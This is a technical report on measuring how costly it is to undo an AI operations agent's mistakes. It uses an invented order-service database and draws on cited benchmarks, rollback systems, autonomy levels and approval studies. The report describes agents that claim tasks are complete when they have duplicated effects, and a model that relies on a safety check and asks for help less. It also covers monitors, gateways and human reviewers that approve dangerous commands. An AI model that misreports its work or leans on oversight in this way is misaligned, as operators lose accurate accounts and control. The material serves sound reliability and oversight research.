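| 12 | 2,012 GB | 6,037 | 165 minutes | Never finishes |

The restore takes about twice as long after a year. The undo of the promotion stops working in the fourth month, when the database is only about a quarter larger, because shoppers add orders faster than the script can copy them. Under the 10 per cent rule, the restore time is valid for nearly two months, until the database has grown by about a tenth. The 90-minute figure is valid for only about two weeks, or 3 per cent growth.

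At one drill a week, the team would never have more than two or three valid times for the promotion, let alone 59. The team would do better to fix the script before running more drills. A script that copies twice as fast would bring the undo down to 47 minutes, and that figure would stay valid for about four months.

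## Check that the agent can carry out the undo itself

The 20 drills of the invented order service show that its engineers can reverse a wrong replica promotion, but not that the operations agent can. The agent might well be faster. In the slowest drill, engineers took seven minutes after noticing the error to decide on the undo and gain access. An agent that needed only one minute would start the copying script at minute 7 instead of 13, with 21,000 writes waiting instead of 39,000, and the whole undo would take 60 minutes instead of 90.

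But the engineers also made judgements that the drill's timings don't show. They checked whether each command had taken effect. They chose the copying script because they knew switching back alone would lose orders. They didn't run it twice, and they would have called for help if it had stalled. An agent has to do all of this, and it starts at a disadvantage because it made the wrong diagnosis in the first place.

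### When the reply gets lost

Suppose the agent refunds a shopper who paid twice. The payment company sends the money, but a network fault loses its reply (a lost acknowledgement), and the agent gets only a timeout. It would get the same timeout if its request had never arrived. In that case it should resend the request, but here that would refund the shopper twice.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how agents cope with this fault in 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or deploying a service. They ran each trial twice from the same starting state, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. A run passed only if the agent finished the task and every effect happened exactly once. They then calculated

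conditional recovery success = pairs that pass both runs / pairs that pass the normal run.

The agents passed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5 per cent. In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, they also passed the paired run with the fault, so conditional recovery success was 46.7 per cent. This rate excludes cases where the agent failed the normal run, so that inability to do the basic task doesn't count as failure to recover. In one storage workflow, for example, no agent passed even without a fault.

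Each of three recovery methods handled a third of the pairs.

| Method | Conditional recovery success | Faulted runs with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Send the call again, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Keep a local journal of calls, then retry | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Attach a key that lets the server recognise a repeat | 53.5% | 45.4% |

These average percentages depend heavily on which workflows and services were tested. With keys, agents recovered every time in five workflows and never in another five. Only three of the 12 services recognised the keys, and three more had other protections, such as a database that won't create the same table twice.

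The main study also used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues repeated it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which passed 79.2 per cent of normal runs. With simple retrying, their conditional recovery success was 21.5 per cent, about half that of the small models. The retries come from the program around the model, so the test doesn't mainly measure the model's judgement.

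When Sah and colleagues enabled all 12 services to recognise keys, the two newer models recovered in 97.2 per cent of pairs and duplicated nothing. In most of the remaining failures, a model gave an invalid response before calling any tool.

### Faults halfway through a change

The timing of the fault matters even more for a multi-step undo. Sah and colleagues tested the two newer models on four such workflows and added a method that looks up the current state before retrying. The table gives conditional recovery success.

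| Fault strikes | Simple retry | Keys | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

Retrying a command is harmless if it was interrupted before changing anything, but almost nothing worked when the interruption came halfway through. All the successes came from one cloud deployment, where the check found the new service already running and the agent could go on to switch the traffic. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next one. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a half-finished upload. An agent may therefore need permission to clean up after an interrupted command, as well as a way to check what state it left.

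An undo that stops halfway belongs in the middle row. *UndoBench* names a fault during compensation as a separate category, but Sah and colleagues did not test it. They also did not test recovery by checkpoint or by compensating actions. Despite the benchmark's name, none of the methods tested reverses an action, so the results are about finishing a task safely. They still apply to the steps of an undo, which are calls that can time out like any others.

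### Current models check first, but a check can mislead

Stronger models do much better when they decide for themselves whether to retry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for payments, e-mail, deployments and similar work. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs. They nearly always checked what had happened before retrying.

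The same six models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs when the first request was delayed instead of lost. The agent checks, finds no refund and sends a second request, and then the first one arrives. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25 per cent. When the network delivered a single request twice, the six models duplicated the action in 74 per cent of runs, because no error appeared to prompt a check.

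A better model cannot completely solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always resends a lost request within ten minutes. If a request is still on its way after ten minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request were lost, so it resends and both take effect. Li proves this for any agent that relies only on what it can observe, unless it knows the longest possible delay.

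Waiting helps if that limit is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking succeeded in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait succeeded in only 84 per cent. When every service offered keys and a small program attached them, 94 per cent of runs succeeded, and the average time was a minute and a half. In the order service, each minute of waiting before the script starts adds five minutes to the undo, so keys are a much better choice.

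An agent has to send the same idempotency key with every attempt at a request. When every service accepted keys, agents attached a key in 98 per cent of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, adding a suffix such as "-retry1".

Two of Li's findings suggest that safeguards can increase duplicates. Services with no way to look up past actions had fewer duplicates (13 per cent) than services with one (about 30 per cent), because agents that couldn't check usually asked a human. And when a safety program notified GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry, the model asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate after delayed requests rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The program's check couldn't detect delayed requests either.

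Retries can also be invisible to the agent, because many client libraries resend failed requests automatically. Adding automatic retries cut the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72 to 50 per cent. A company should turn them off for any call that isn't safe to repeat.

The company also cannot rely on the agent's own account, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs that produced a duplicate.

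### Undo the failed repair, then try another

Some agents already undo their own work as part of a repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system with separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a failed repair. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and scores its severity:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

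where the weights w are positive numbers. If severity after the attempt is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and may try something else, up to nine times. In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15 and climbs to 30 after a bad software update, and the undo brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. They prove that severity between attempts never exceeds its starting value if three assumptions hold.

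- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- The undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- An attempt contains a limited number of commands, set at 20.

The guarantee doesn't cover the time during an attempt. Customers would still experience the severity of 30 until the undo finished.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. STRATUS rejects any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that has. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps a stack of changed settings in Kubernetes and restores them in reverse order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough for application data or for effects outside the system. In the order service, restoring the recorded state exactly would erase every order placed since the promotion.

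The rule might not even trigger an undo there. A wrong promotion can silence an alert while leaving orders behind on the original database. The severity score doesn't count missing orders, so STRATUS would probably keep the promotion.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two sets of staged failures, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They also tried it without the undo, and without any retries.

| Version | Repaired in AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Repaired in ITBench (18 problems) |
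|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent with GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |

In AIOpsLab, the agent made nine repairs with the undo and three without it. A failed attempt often left the system in a worse state, which made the next attempt harder. In ITBench, the undo made no difference to the success rate. Restarting the affected programs cleared eight of the problems because the injected faults, unlike a real configuration error, didn't survive a restart. The AIOpsLab result is therefore better evidence for undoing before retrying, although it comes from only 13 problems. Neither score measures whether the undo restored the earlier state exactly.

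In *SREGym*, Clark and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later ran STRATUS with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. They score a repair by whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy at the end, so their scores don't show how often an undo worked along the way. A stronger model may need the undo less often because its first repair is more likely to be right.

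Busy systems also make the severity rule less reliable. In the overlapping failures staged by Tian and colleagues, 39 to 76 per cent of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault. The rule may undo a good repair if an unrelated fault starts during it, or keep a bad repair if an unrelated fault ends during it.

There is little other evidence on agent-run undo. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers had proposed rollback mechanisms for agents but almost never measured whether they worked. It recommends injecting faults and scoring the recovery rate, the state lost and the cost against a stated objective. The order service's drills are similar. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, notes that the evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

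### What the safeguards need

Each safeguard depends on something that the company or its suppliers have to build first.

| Safeguard | Needs | Can still fail if |
|---|---|---|
| A key on every call | A server that remembers keys and returns the first result for a repeat | The agent changes the key, or the server forgets it |
| A state check before retrying | A way to look up each effect, and a known limit on delays | The request is still on its way |
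| Saved prior state | Storage, version numbers and permission to write the state back | Somebody has changed the same data since |
| An undo run by a separate program | A tested inverse for every allowed action, and a log that survives a crash | The system is in a state that nobody planned for |

The server has to store keys for longer than the slowest undo takes, and keep them through a restart. Sah and colleagues kept them in memory for one run at a time, so their 97.2 per cent figure doesn't cover a server that restarts during the undo.

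Restoring an agent's memory from saved state can cause it to repeat actions. If engineers restore an agent to a checkpoint from before it sent a refund, it has no record of the refund and may send another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment through checkpoint rollback. Engineers should therefore store the log of completed steps outside the agent, where a rollback can't erase it.

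The case for a separate undo program is that it does the same thing every time. The STRATUS undo agent, for example, reverses the recorded changes mechanically, without a language model choosing the steps. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies the idea to repairs in general. A model proposes a repair built from seven permitted types of action, and a conventional program checks the repair's scope and looks for conflicts before anything runs. If the program rejects the proposal, it returns the reason, and the model has up to three attempts. The model still needs to choose well, but it can't run a command outside the permitted set.

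*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of network configuration, offers some support. Agents completed more tasks when engineers had written and tested the sequence of steps once, in a layer below the agent, than when agents worked from low-level commands. But the study had only four runs per interface level under faults.

A fixed program is less useful when an interruption leaves something unexpected, such as the lock file in *UndoBench*. A model might work out that the file is safe to delete, but it might also delete a lock that another program needs. For a database of customers' orders, it would be sensible to let the program handle known states and have the agent call an engineer about any others.

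The program also needs rules for steps that depend on each other. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for AI-generated workflows, treats a group of related steps as one unit. It rejects a compensation that would leave an active record depending on a cancelled one, such as a shipment for a cancelled order. It logs each compensation as a new step and never deletes earlier steps, so a program that crashes partway can read how far it got. A compensation can also fail, but the design of Planarian, a recovery system listed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, assumes that compensating actions exist and succeed.

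### A test plan for the order-service agent

The order service's team gives its agent a tool that runs the copying script, switches the cells back and issues refunds, and the agent decides when to use it. The plan, like the service, is invented. It uses the same full-size copy and recorded traffic as the engineers' drills. In every run except the last, the agent has wrongly promoted the replica.

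| Staged condition | Result required to pass |
|---|---|
| No further fault | The completion test passes |
| A command to switch one cell never arrives | The agent notices and sends it again |
| The reply to a refund gets lost | The shopper receives one refund |
| A refund takes effect ten minutes late | The shopper receives one refund, even if an engineer has to take over |
| The script and the agent stop after 20 minutes of copying | The undo resumes, and every order appears exactly once |
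| The tool stops after switching two of the four cells | The agent finishes the switch without losing orders from either database |
| Someone has already wiped the original database | The agent leaves the promoted copy running and calls an engineer |
| The original database has really failed | The agent leaves the correct promotion in place |

The organiser pairs each run that has an extra fault with one that doesn't, as in *UndoBench*, and checks the results against the company's separate log of confirmations rather than the agent's own report. In some runs nobody tells the agent about its mistake, so that the organiser can measure how long it takes to notice.

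The fifth condition tests an undo interrupted halfway. Suppose the script starts at minute 13, as in the slowest drill, with 39,000 writes waiting. After 20 minutes it has copied 75,000 writes, but shoppers have added 60,000, so 24,000 are still waiting. The organiser then stops the script and the agent. A new agent with no memory of the undo takes five minutes to restart the script, by which time the backlog has returned to 39,000.

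If the script saved its position, it needs another 52 minutes, and the whole undo takes 1 hour 55 minutes. If it has to start again from the first order, it must work through 114,000 writes, and the undo takes 3 hours 35 minutes, assuming recognising a copied write takes as long as copying it. If the script can't recognise copied writes, it may duplicate 75,000 of them.

An interruption during the switch is shorter but more dangerous. It leaves two cells writing to the original database and two to the promoted copy, with 200 tenants on each. An agent that checks only whether the original database accepts writes will wrongly conclude that the undo is complete. The agent has to check all four cells, copy the remaining orders from the two still on the promoted copy, and then switch those two cells.

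The team also sets a time limit for the agent. If the agent notices the mistake after six minutes, spends 15 minutes on failed attempts and then calls an engineer who needs seven minutes to decide and gain access, the script starts at minute 28. By then 84,000 writes are waiting, and the undo takes 165 minutes instead of 90. After two or three minutes without progress, the agent should hand over to the engineer and list the steps it has completed.

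The results need a separate row for each condition, because an average could hide an undo that always fails when interrupted. Even after twenty passes under one condition, the upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9 per cent. Agent-run tests take far less of the engineers' time than drills, so the team can run more of them. But the same model may respond the same way each time it faces the same situation, so the team should vary the load, the timing and the wording of the alerts.

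A new model, prompt or tool description should void the agent's drill results, even if the undo script is unchanged. When Li removed one sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates on faults that a check could have resolved rose from 29 to 51 per cent for the weaker models and from 4 to 7 per cent for the strongest. The engineers' drill results would still be valid after such a change, so the undo-cost record should list agent-run and engineer-run undos separately.

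## Set what an agent may do alone from the measured undo cost

The team running the invented order service can now decide when its operations agent may promote the database replica without asking. The decision depends on how often the agent is wrong, the undo cost of a mistake, and how much harm the original fault does while the agent waits for a human. The agent's autonomy threshold is the limit beyond which it has to ask.

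Waiting for a human can also cost money, even when it seems safer. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the application, but the user loses the deposit. In the order service, shops that can't take orders keep losing sales until somebody answers the agent's question.

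### Compare acting with waiting

Suppose a fault affects N0 tenants and a human needs D minutes to decide what to do. If the agent asks first, the wait costs N0 × D tenant-minutes. If it acts at once and is right, there is no wait. If it is wrong, which happens with probability p, somebody has to undo the action at a cost of U tenant-minutes, and the original fault continues for D minutes while a human decides. Acting therefore costs p × (U + N0 × D) on average, which is less than the cost of waiting when

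p < (N0 × D) / (U + N0 × D).

This assumes that the human is always right and that someone calls the human as soon as the action fails. It also counts a tenant twice if both the fault and the undo affect it, which makes the threshold slightly too low.

Suppose a fault affects the 100 tenants in one cell of the order service, the agent attributes the fault to the shared database, and the on-call engineer needs 15 minutes to decide. Waiting for that decision adds 100 × 15 = 1,500 tenant-minutes of impact. A wrong promotion affects 400 tenants, so U is 400 times the number of minutes the undo takes.

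| Undo time used | U in tenant-minutes | The agent may act if it is wrong less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, the objective | 6,000 | 20% |
| 90 minutes, the slowest drill | 36,000 | 4% |

An agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would act alone if the company relied on its recovery objective, but would ask first if the company used the measured undo time. If the undo takes 90 minutes, acting alone loses an average of 3,750 tenant-minutes per incident and asking first loses 1,500, so relying on the objective loses an extra 2,250.

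Both rows assume that the undo works. Suppose a failed undo leaves the 400 tenants without normal service for 24 hours, which is 576,000 tenant-minutes. Twenty successful drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9 per cent, at which U is about 111,000 and the threshold falls to 1.3 per cent. With 59 successful drills, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5 per cent, U is 63,000 and the threshold is 2.3 per cent. The extra 39 drills allow the agent to act alone with a higher error rate, although they don't improve the undo itself.

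These two thresholds use cautious bounds rather than expected values. The average drill took 40 minutes, which would give a threshold of 8.6 per cent if the undo never failed. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the 20 drills gives a simple estimate of the expected failure rate, 1 in 22, which lowers the threshold to 3.5 per cent.

Since the formula compares averages, a company that only wants to minimise average disruption should use expected values. Cautious bounds make the agent ask more often, which seems sensible while there are few drills, because an unnecessary question causes at most 1,500 tenant-minutes of disruption and a failed undo causes hundreds of times as much. In this example, an agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has to ask either way.

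U also depends on which person or program will carry out the undo. If the agent reverses its own mistakes, U has to come from drills run by agents, because *UndoBench* showed that agents that finish a task under normal conditions often fail when a reply gets lost.

### The threshold moves with the load

The same promotion can be acceptable at night and too risky at noon, because the copying script falls behind when shoppers place more orders.

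| Time of day | Undo time | The agent may act if it is wrong less often than |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 47 minutes | 7.4% |
| Ordinary day | 90 minutes | 4.0% |
| Busy lunchtime | 350 minutes | 1.1% |

A larger fault, by contrast, raises the threshold. If all 400 tenants on the database have already lost service, waiting adds 6,000 tenant-minutes of lost service and the daytime threshold rises to 14 per cent, so an agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time should act at once.

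The human's delay also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that passes difficult questions to experts. Each question lengthens the queue for later ones, so the best threshold for asking depends on the backlog. If the order service's engineer is busy with another incident and needs 45 minutes, the daytime threshold for the one-cell fault rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

This gives the agent more freedom when several faults may overlap and are harder to diagnose correctly. The company should therefore measure the agent's error rate separately for such conditions instead of using its average.

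### Measure how often the agent is wrong

A company should check that an agent's stated confidence predicts whether it is right before using that confidence to set p. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested this with six open models that diagnosed why a simulated robot had failed to pick up or find an object. When the models saw only camera images, their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. They also moved the option "cannot be determined" from last to first place for six combinations of model and failure type. In three of the six, this cut refusals from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent. The models were small, and today's best ones may judge themselves better.

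Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs. They derive a similar threshold, which they note is a classical result about the value of information. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 10 more because somebody has to undo it and start over, and a question costs 3. At those costs, the robot should act without asking if it is wrong less than 41 per cent of the time. If a question costs 6, the limit rises to 76 per cent, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask. The models asked questions at about the same rate regardless of what a question cost.

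For the order service, the team measures p by counting how many of the agent's proposed promotions were wrong, including those an engineer blocked. By the same calculation used for the drills, the team needs 74 correct proposals in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 4 per cent, and more than 200 for a threshold of 1.3 per cent. Few databases need that many promotions, so most of the evidence would have to come from staged faults. Until the team has that evidence, the agent should keep asking for approval.

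### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Engineers also misdiagnose faults. If the human is wrong with probability h, and a human mistake costs as much to undo as the agent's, the condition for acting becomes

p < (N0 × D + h × U) / (U + N0 × D).

With the 90-minute undo, the threshold rises from 4 to 8.8 per cent if the engineer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and to 13.6 per cent if the engineer is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

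The formula assumes the engineer makes an independent diagnosis, but many reviewers only approve what the agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

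This was a company's study of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less reason to be careful. An engineer responsible for a production database would probably do better. But even a much better reviewer might catch only some of the agent's mistakes. If the reviewer catches a share c of them and approves the rest, the threshold is

p < (N0 × D) / (c × U + N0 × D).

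With c at 13.6 per cent, this gives 23 per cent. If the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time, asking such a reviewer about a promotion loses more tenant-minutes than it saves, because the shops wait 15 minutes and most of the mistakes go ahead anyway. Improving the review is better, since a careful engineer would still cut the average cost from 3,750 tenant-minutes to 1,500.

Asking less often is one way to do this. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a system that stops for approval too often trains people to approve everything. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when an engineer has time for only a few requests, average cost is lowest if the system sends the cases in which review saves the most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for limiting AI systems that write, defend and test software, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement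 before they see the machine's. The order service's approval screen could show the alerts and measurements first, and reveal the proposed promotion only after the engineer enters a diagnosis.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### GuardedAct tries repairs in a simulation

GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, uses a score instead of measured undo times. It first runs each proposed repair in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the services that replays the last five minutes of measurements. The blast radius is

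B = sum of w(s) × p(s)

over every service s within three connections of the one the agent wants to change. Here w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the share of the simulated minute in which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50 per cent longer or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. A service with a traffic weight of 0.5 that is degraded for 30 of the 60 seconds adds 0.25.

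GuardedAct then uses B to calculate the rollback confidence described earlier. The calculation also uses the largest blast radius among the proposed repairs and a fixed reversibility score r for the type of action. The agent acts alone if the rollback confidence is at least 0.6.

The researchers tested this on a social-network application with 30 running components. They injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times and compared four methods. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

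| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Model limited to five action types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Rollback worked when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in collateral damage came from limiting the model to five types of action, which any company can do without a simulator. The sandbox and the threshold account for the rest, but they also send more than a third of actions to a human. GuardedAct's average recovery time was 61 seconds, which can't include a realistic wait for a human. If every action sent to a human took 15 minutes, the waiting would add more than five minutes to the average.

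Raising the threshold reduces harm, but humans must review more actions and fewer services recover. At a threshold of 0.3, humans reviewed 5 per cent of actions, 94 per cent of services recovered and the harm rate was 12 per cent. At 0.9, humans reviewed 80 per cent of actions, recovery fell to 65 per cent and the harm rate fell to below 2 per cent. The paper recommends a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where humans review 28 to 50 per cent of actions.

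Lowering the threshold to 0.3 increased recovery, but removing it altogether reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. Both results can be true only if a few actions that score below 0.3 cause most of the failed recoveries. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by blocking those actions alone.

The reversibility scores are a weak point. They are based on 30 recoveries, an average of only six per type of action. A restart gets the same score on every service, whether recovery takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The scores strongly affect which actions pass the 0.6 threshold.

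| Action | Reversibility score r | The agent may act alone if the blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | Any size |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of the worst candidate's |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% of the worst candidate's |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of the worst candidate's |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the worst candidate's |

A configuration rollback always passes, even if it reaches all 2,000 tenants of the order service. A restart needs approval if it is the only proposal, but it can go ahead if the model adds a far more damaging option, like the cell drain in the earlier example. A limit in tenant-minutes avoids this because an action's undo cost doesn't depend on the alternatives.

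The sandbox is still useful where no drill exists, because it can estimate the reach of an action that nobody has tried. According to the paper, its simulation misses some production behaviour and relies on a complete map of the services.

### Refuse when nobody has measured

GuardedAct's score lets a small blast radius make up for poor reversibility, and the tenant-minute threshold lets a very low error rate justify a high undo cost. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, reject such trade-offs. Their platform automatically improves AI agents. It reads records of an agent's failures, writes a change to the agent's instructions or tools, and asks a verifier, often another language model, to approve the change. A change may go live without a human only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured that the verifier is good enough.

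Verifier strength is the correlation between the verifier's decisions and those of a trusted reference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that approves everything. Wang and Qi argue that even a strong verifier can't justify an irreversible change, because its occasional mistakes would be permanent. They also argue that easy rollback doesn't make up for a weak verifier, because the platform would keep making and reversing bad changes.

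They had good reason to insist on measuring, because one of the platform's own verifiers had seemed to work only because it reported no error. It was supposed to mark down training data dominated by a few examples, but in the configuration used in production it returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data was. The researchers suggest a simple test, which is to remove the information the verifier is meant to score and see whether its score changes. The order service's team could test the agent's diagnosis the same way, by removing the evidence of a database failure from the alerts and checking that the agent no longer proposes a promotion.

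Wang and Qi also tested rollback on simulated airline customer service. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's instructions returned its behaviour to the original, within normal variation between runs. When they instead hid the old instructions and had a model write an undo, results on the 30 training tasks matched the original about 16 percentage points less often than normal variation would explain.

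While the changes were deployed, they altered the outcome of 17 per cent of tasks beyond normal variation, and even a perfect rollback to the old instructions could not repair those outcomes. About as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure, so the average success rate hardly moved. A company watching only that average would have missed the effect on individual customers.

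These results concern changes to agents, not to infrastructure, and the researchers tested only instruction changes end to end. With 20 test tasks, they also could not show statistically that weaker verifiers choose worse changes, which would have required about 220. For a database, keeping the old version is not enough. After a wrong promotion, the original database still exists, so the change would pass that part of the rule even though switching straight back loses orders.

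It still makes sense for an infrastructure agent to refuse to act when a measurement is missing. The formula can't produce a threshold without it, and an optimistic guess would have the same effect as using the recovery objective instead of the drill result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies a similar rule to isolating a production machine. The AI may do this alone only if automatic restoration exists and has passed a test. Otherwise, a human must approve each case. Under the proposal, each company decides how fast and reliable the restoration must be.

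For the order service, the agent's accuracy and the undo cost of its actions should each meet a minimum standard. Once both do, it is reasonable to let a more accurate agent take actions with a higher undo cost. If 400 tenants are offline, a strict limit on undo cost could make them wait for a human even though the agent is almost certainly right.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google decides what its operations agents may do. It uses five levels.

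| Level | The AI's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Everything |
| L1 | Monitors and investigates | Chooses and carries out the repair |
| L2 | Also carries out the repair | Approves it first |
| L3 | Approves and carries out repairs in well-defined cases | Handles new situations |
| L4 | Handles the whole incident, including rollbacks | None during the incident |

Google's AI Operator agent works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move up from L2, an agent must show a sustained success rate against repairs that human experts have verified.

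AI Operator can't change production directly. It sends each request to a separate safety gateway, which offers a curated and filtered list of tools and carries out the repair itself. Before acting, the gateway does a dry run to predict the result and the blast radius. It also checks that the action belongs to an open incident and whether other actions are in progress. If the agent asks to act alone (L3) but the risk looks high, the gateway downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

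The risk assessment accounts for deployments in progress, active incidents, the time of day and how much more unreliability the service is allowed that period. Draining a cell may therefore be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk at a regional peak. The paper doesn't list measured undo cost among the inputs. Google may consider it when deciding which actions qualify for L3, but the paper gives no rule for this and doesn't report how often AI Operator's actions were wrong.

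A dry run can't supply the missing undo time, because it predicts only what an action will do. The order service could add an undo-time check to a gateway like Google's. Before a promotion, the gateway would look up the latest valid drill, adjust its undo time for current traffic and calculate the threshold. If the latest drill had expired or the record was blank, the gateway would downgrade the request.

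### Some harms need their own limits

A limit in tenant-minutes doesn't cover many kinds of harm. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, no shop loses service, but the disclosure can't be undone. *Can You Undo It?* therefore puts disclosure in the class of actions that an agent may never take alone.

Tenant-minutes don't account for lost data either. After the wrong promotion, engineers could switch back at minute 13 and discard 39,000 writes. That takes about 35 minutes, which is only 14,000 tenant-minutes, so the threshold would rise from 4 to almost 10 per cent. The action would look safer even though switching back throws away customers' orders.

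The company should therefore apply separate limits before it calculates anything. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes such limits for changes to AI agents, under which a high score can't offset a failed mandatory check, such as one on access to data. Anthropic similarly designed the automatic check in its coding agent never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. For the order service, the company could bar the agent from disclosing customer data and from taking any action whose tested undo loses confirmed orders, regardless of the threshold.

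Separate limits can be hard to set because somebody has to choose how many lost orders are too many. But that choice is easier to discuss openly than a single score that has already converted lost orders and minutes of downtime into the same unit.

### Cheap undo can encourage careless actions

Bhatia and Neuman suggest that easy, reliable recovery creates a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks because someone or something else bears the consequences. Developers who know they can easily reverse a mistake may put less work into preventing it. Bhatia and Neuman have not tested this hypothesis.

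Companies that sell coding agents encourage users to give them more freedom because changes can be undone. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* promotes checkpoints, which save the code before each change, as a reason to attempt "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". The checkpoints don't cover commands the agent runs in a terminal. The documentation for Cline, another coding agent, likewise says checkpoints make automatic approval practical.

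People can give an agent more freedom and still supervise it closely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This works for a programmer at a screen, but less well when an agent promotes a replica while the engineer is asleep.

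The same study found that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions appeared irreversible. A language model made that judgement from single actions, and nobody tried to undo them, so the figure is weak evidence that the other 99.2 per cent are easy to reverse.

The moral hazard also appears in the threshold formula. Suppose the team doubles the speed of the copying script, so the undo takes 47 minutes instead of 90. The threshold rises from 4 to 7.4 per cent, and an agent that is wrong 3 per cent of the time now loses an average of 609 tenant-minutes per promotion instead of 1,125. But if the company then switches to a cheaper model that is wrong just under 7.4 per cent of the time, the average loss rises to almost 1,500 tenant-minutes, about the same as waiting for a human, and the company loses the whole benefit of the faster script.

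A simple remedy is to set a maximum error rate for the agent and keep that limit unchanged when the undo improves. Wang and Qi don't let one measurement offset the other, which is useful here because a faster undo then benefits customers instead of allowing the agent more errors.

### Small actions add up

An agent can stay within its limit on every action and still cause too much disruption over a month. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each spend up to $50,000 on an order, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a warning about rising prices reached all the agents, many bought at once. Every purchase was within its limit, but the company's total exposure averaged 2.4 times the amount it was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents and the same total limit, it was 48 times that amount.

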